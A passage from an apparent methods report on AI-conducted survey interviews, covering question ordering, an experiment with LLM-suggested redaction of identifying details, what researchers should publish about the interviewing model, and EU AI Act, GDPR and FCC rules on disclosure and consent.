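The 400 have to be a random selection, which is hard to achieve if some people refuse to let researchers look them up. The register may also contain mistakes, or researchers may match someone with the wrong entry. The 11 points are an average, so if young people exaggerated more than old people, subtracting 11 from both groups would leave both estimates wrong. Comparing age groups therefore requires enough checks in each.

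There is no register of people's opinions, and the web-form group cannot replace one in this calculation because different people filled in the form. Subtracting the difference between the two groups from the AI result gives the web-form result again.

### Protecting people's own answers

Asking the main closed questions before the conversation takes no extra work and keeps the conversation from influencing the answers, but people may then spend the conversation defending the answers they gave. Researchers who worry about both effects can randomly assign half the respondents to answer the closed questions first and half to answer them afterwards. They can then take their percentages from the group that answered first and compare the two groups to see how far the interview moved opinions.

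Researchers need other measures to keep respondents from using chatbots. Li and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, which slows respondents who use a chatbot but does not stop them from retyping its answers. Guven and colleagues had students come to the university and type their answers in a room next to the interviewers'. That is a strong safeguard for a study of 41 students, but it gives up the scale and reach that make AI interviews attractive.

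### Letting people take details back

When a chatbot gets people to talk freely, they also name their employer, school and graduation year. These details seldom help the analysis, but together they can identify someone. Li and colleagues tested a way to remove them in an interview about using AI in job applications, run on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. After the interview, they randomly assigned 188 Americans from Prolific to three groups. One group submitted the transcript unchanged, and the second could edit it freely. For the third, an LLM underlined possible identifying details and suggested replacing each with a label, such as "[NAME1]", or with something vaguer, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". People could accept or ignore each suggestion.

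AI suggestions cut the number of identifying details by 41%. Free editing increased it by almost 3%, because some people added information. After editing, the transcripts contained an average of 0.11 identifying details per message with AI suggestions, 0.26 with free editing and 0.25 with no editing. These averages exaggerate the benefit of the suggestions a little. A 41% cut that ends at 0.11 must have started at about 0.18, so the group with AI suggestions had apparently revealed less even before editing. That could be chance, or people may have been more careful because the researchers had told them an AI would look for private details.

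The answers were similarly relevant, clear and specific in all three groups, with average quality scores between 4.9 and 5.2 out of 8. GPT-5 scored the answers after the researchers had compared its scores with their own on a subset. The scores measure the general quality of each answer, so they might not reflect the loss of a place name that mattered to a study of regional differences. Li and colleagues also note that they tested only one moderately sensitive topic.

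The people who had revealed the most identifying details got the least protection. The top quarter started with about 13 details each and removed 36% of them, while those who had revealed the least started with about 3.5 and removed 62%. People in the two editing groups felt equally in control of their privacy, so asking respondents whether they feel safe is a poor way to measure how well they are protected.

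Editing also can't keep details from the company that runs the model, because the interview has already passed through its servers. Li and colleagues told participants that OpenAI would store their data for up to 30 days and not train on it. Researchers who want to keep the details from any outside company also need a locally hosted model.

### What to publish

To judge an AI interview, readers need to know which model asked the questions, what its instructions were and whether anyone checked its work. The task force divides this information into two tiers.

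The required tier is short enough for a few sentences in a methods note. Researchers should state what the AI did, describe this in plain language, say whether and how people checked it, and give the number of human respondents. The enhanced tier is for readers who want to examine or repeat the study:

- how the researchers accessed the model, on which dates, and why they chose it
- whether the system kept a memory of earlier conversations
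- any known biases, and whether the researchers can release the transcripts
- the model's name and version, any additional training, and any documents it could look up
- settings such as temperature, the prompts and the code

The task force urges journals to require the enhanced tier. It accepts that researchers who use a commercial interviewing platform may not know some of these things, and asks them to say so when they don't.

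AAPOR's members have since written similar rules into their professional code. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), as amended in June, requires researchers to disclose the AI's tasks and any human checks when they release results. They must also disclose the instructions they gave a chatbot, which the task force had put in its enhanced tier. If anyone asks how they supervised and monitored their interviewers, researchers must provide details within 30 days.

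The code requires researchers to name the software that categorised answers, but it doesn't explicitly require them to name the software that asked the questions. A pollster could apparently comply by publishing the prompt without naming the model. Readers learn little from the prompt alone, because the same prompt can work well on one model and badly on another. Researchers should publish the model's name and version even when this isn't required.

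Publishing transcripts is harder. They are the best evidence of what the interviewer did, but the code forbids releasing anything that could identify participants without their permission, and specifically mentions AI-assisted identification. Li and colleagues warn that LLMs with web search make it easier to identify people from detailed interviews. Releasing only the interviewer's questions does not solve the problem, because many of them repeat what the respondent said. A reasonable compromise is to publish the prompt, the settings and the coders' tallies, and to let other researchers read the edited transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

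### Legal duties

In the European Union, researchers must usually make sure people know they are talking to an AI. This rule, in Article 50 of the AI Act, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law adopted in July, postponed some other duties but not this one.

The provider of the system must design it so that people are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, an interactive AI system must count as AI under the Act, be intended to interact with people, and communicate directly with them. An AI interviewer meets these conditions. A team that builds its own interviewer may count as the provider, and a realistic voice on the telephone would hardly make it obvious that the interviewer is an AI.

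Providers of systems that generate speech also have to mark it as AI-generated. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The Act's exception for scientific research is limited. According to Mondaq's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, the transparency duties still apply if researchers put the system into service, or use its output, outside a scientific context. A chatbot may therefore be exempt in a university experiment but not in a company's customer survey.

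The main US rule concerns telephone calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains that callers who use them need people's express consent beforehand, except in an emergency or under an exemption, and that the message must identify who is responsible for the call.

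Survey companies can get this consent when people join a panel. Getting it is harder for surveys that dial random numbers, because the people they call have not agreed to anything in advance. One of the task force's sample statements describes an AI voice interviewing 1,000 adults reached this way, 80% of them on mobile phones. Researchers running such a survey would need an exemption or some other way to get consent first. A human could make the call and ask permission, but that would bring back much of the cost that the AI was supposed to save.

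Legal requirements to disclose during a call that the voice is an AI have been slower to arrive. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed one, and the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* lists a bill that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. Researchers have good reason to tell participants anyway. The AAPOR code forbids misleading participants unnecessarily, and Rothschild and colleagues recommend a separate, clearly labelled part of the consent form for AI interviewing, with an opt-out where feasible. They accept telling participants afterwards only in special cases, such as a study of whether people can recognise an AI, and only if the risks are minimal.

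AI interviews make data protection law harder to follow. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), researchers who send interviews to a commercial model provider need a data processing agreement, and Guven and colleagues think it is difficult to be sure that large providers comply. The regulation also gives extra protection to information about health, religion and political opinions, which people may volunteer in an open conversation about something else. The task force warns that consumer versions of AI products may keep what people type or use it for training. A student who runs interviews through a personal chatbot account could therefore give respondents' answers to a company that has not agreed to protect them.
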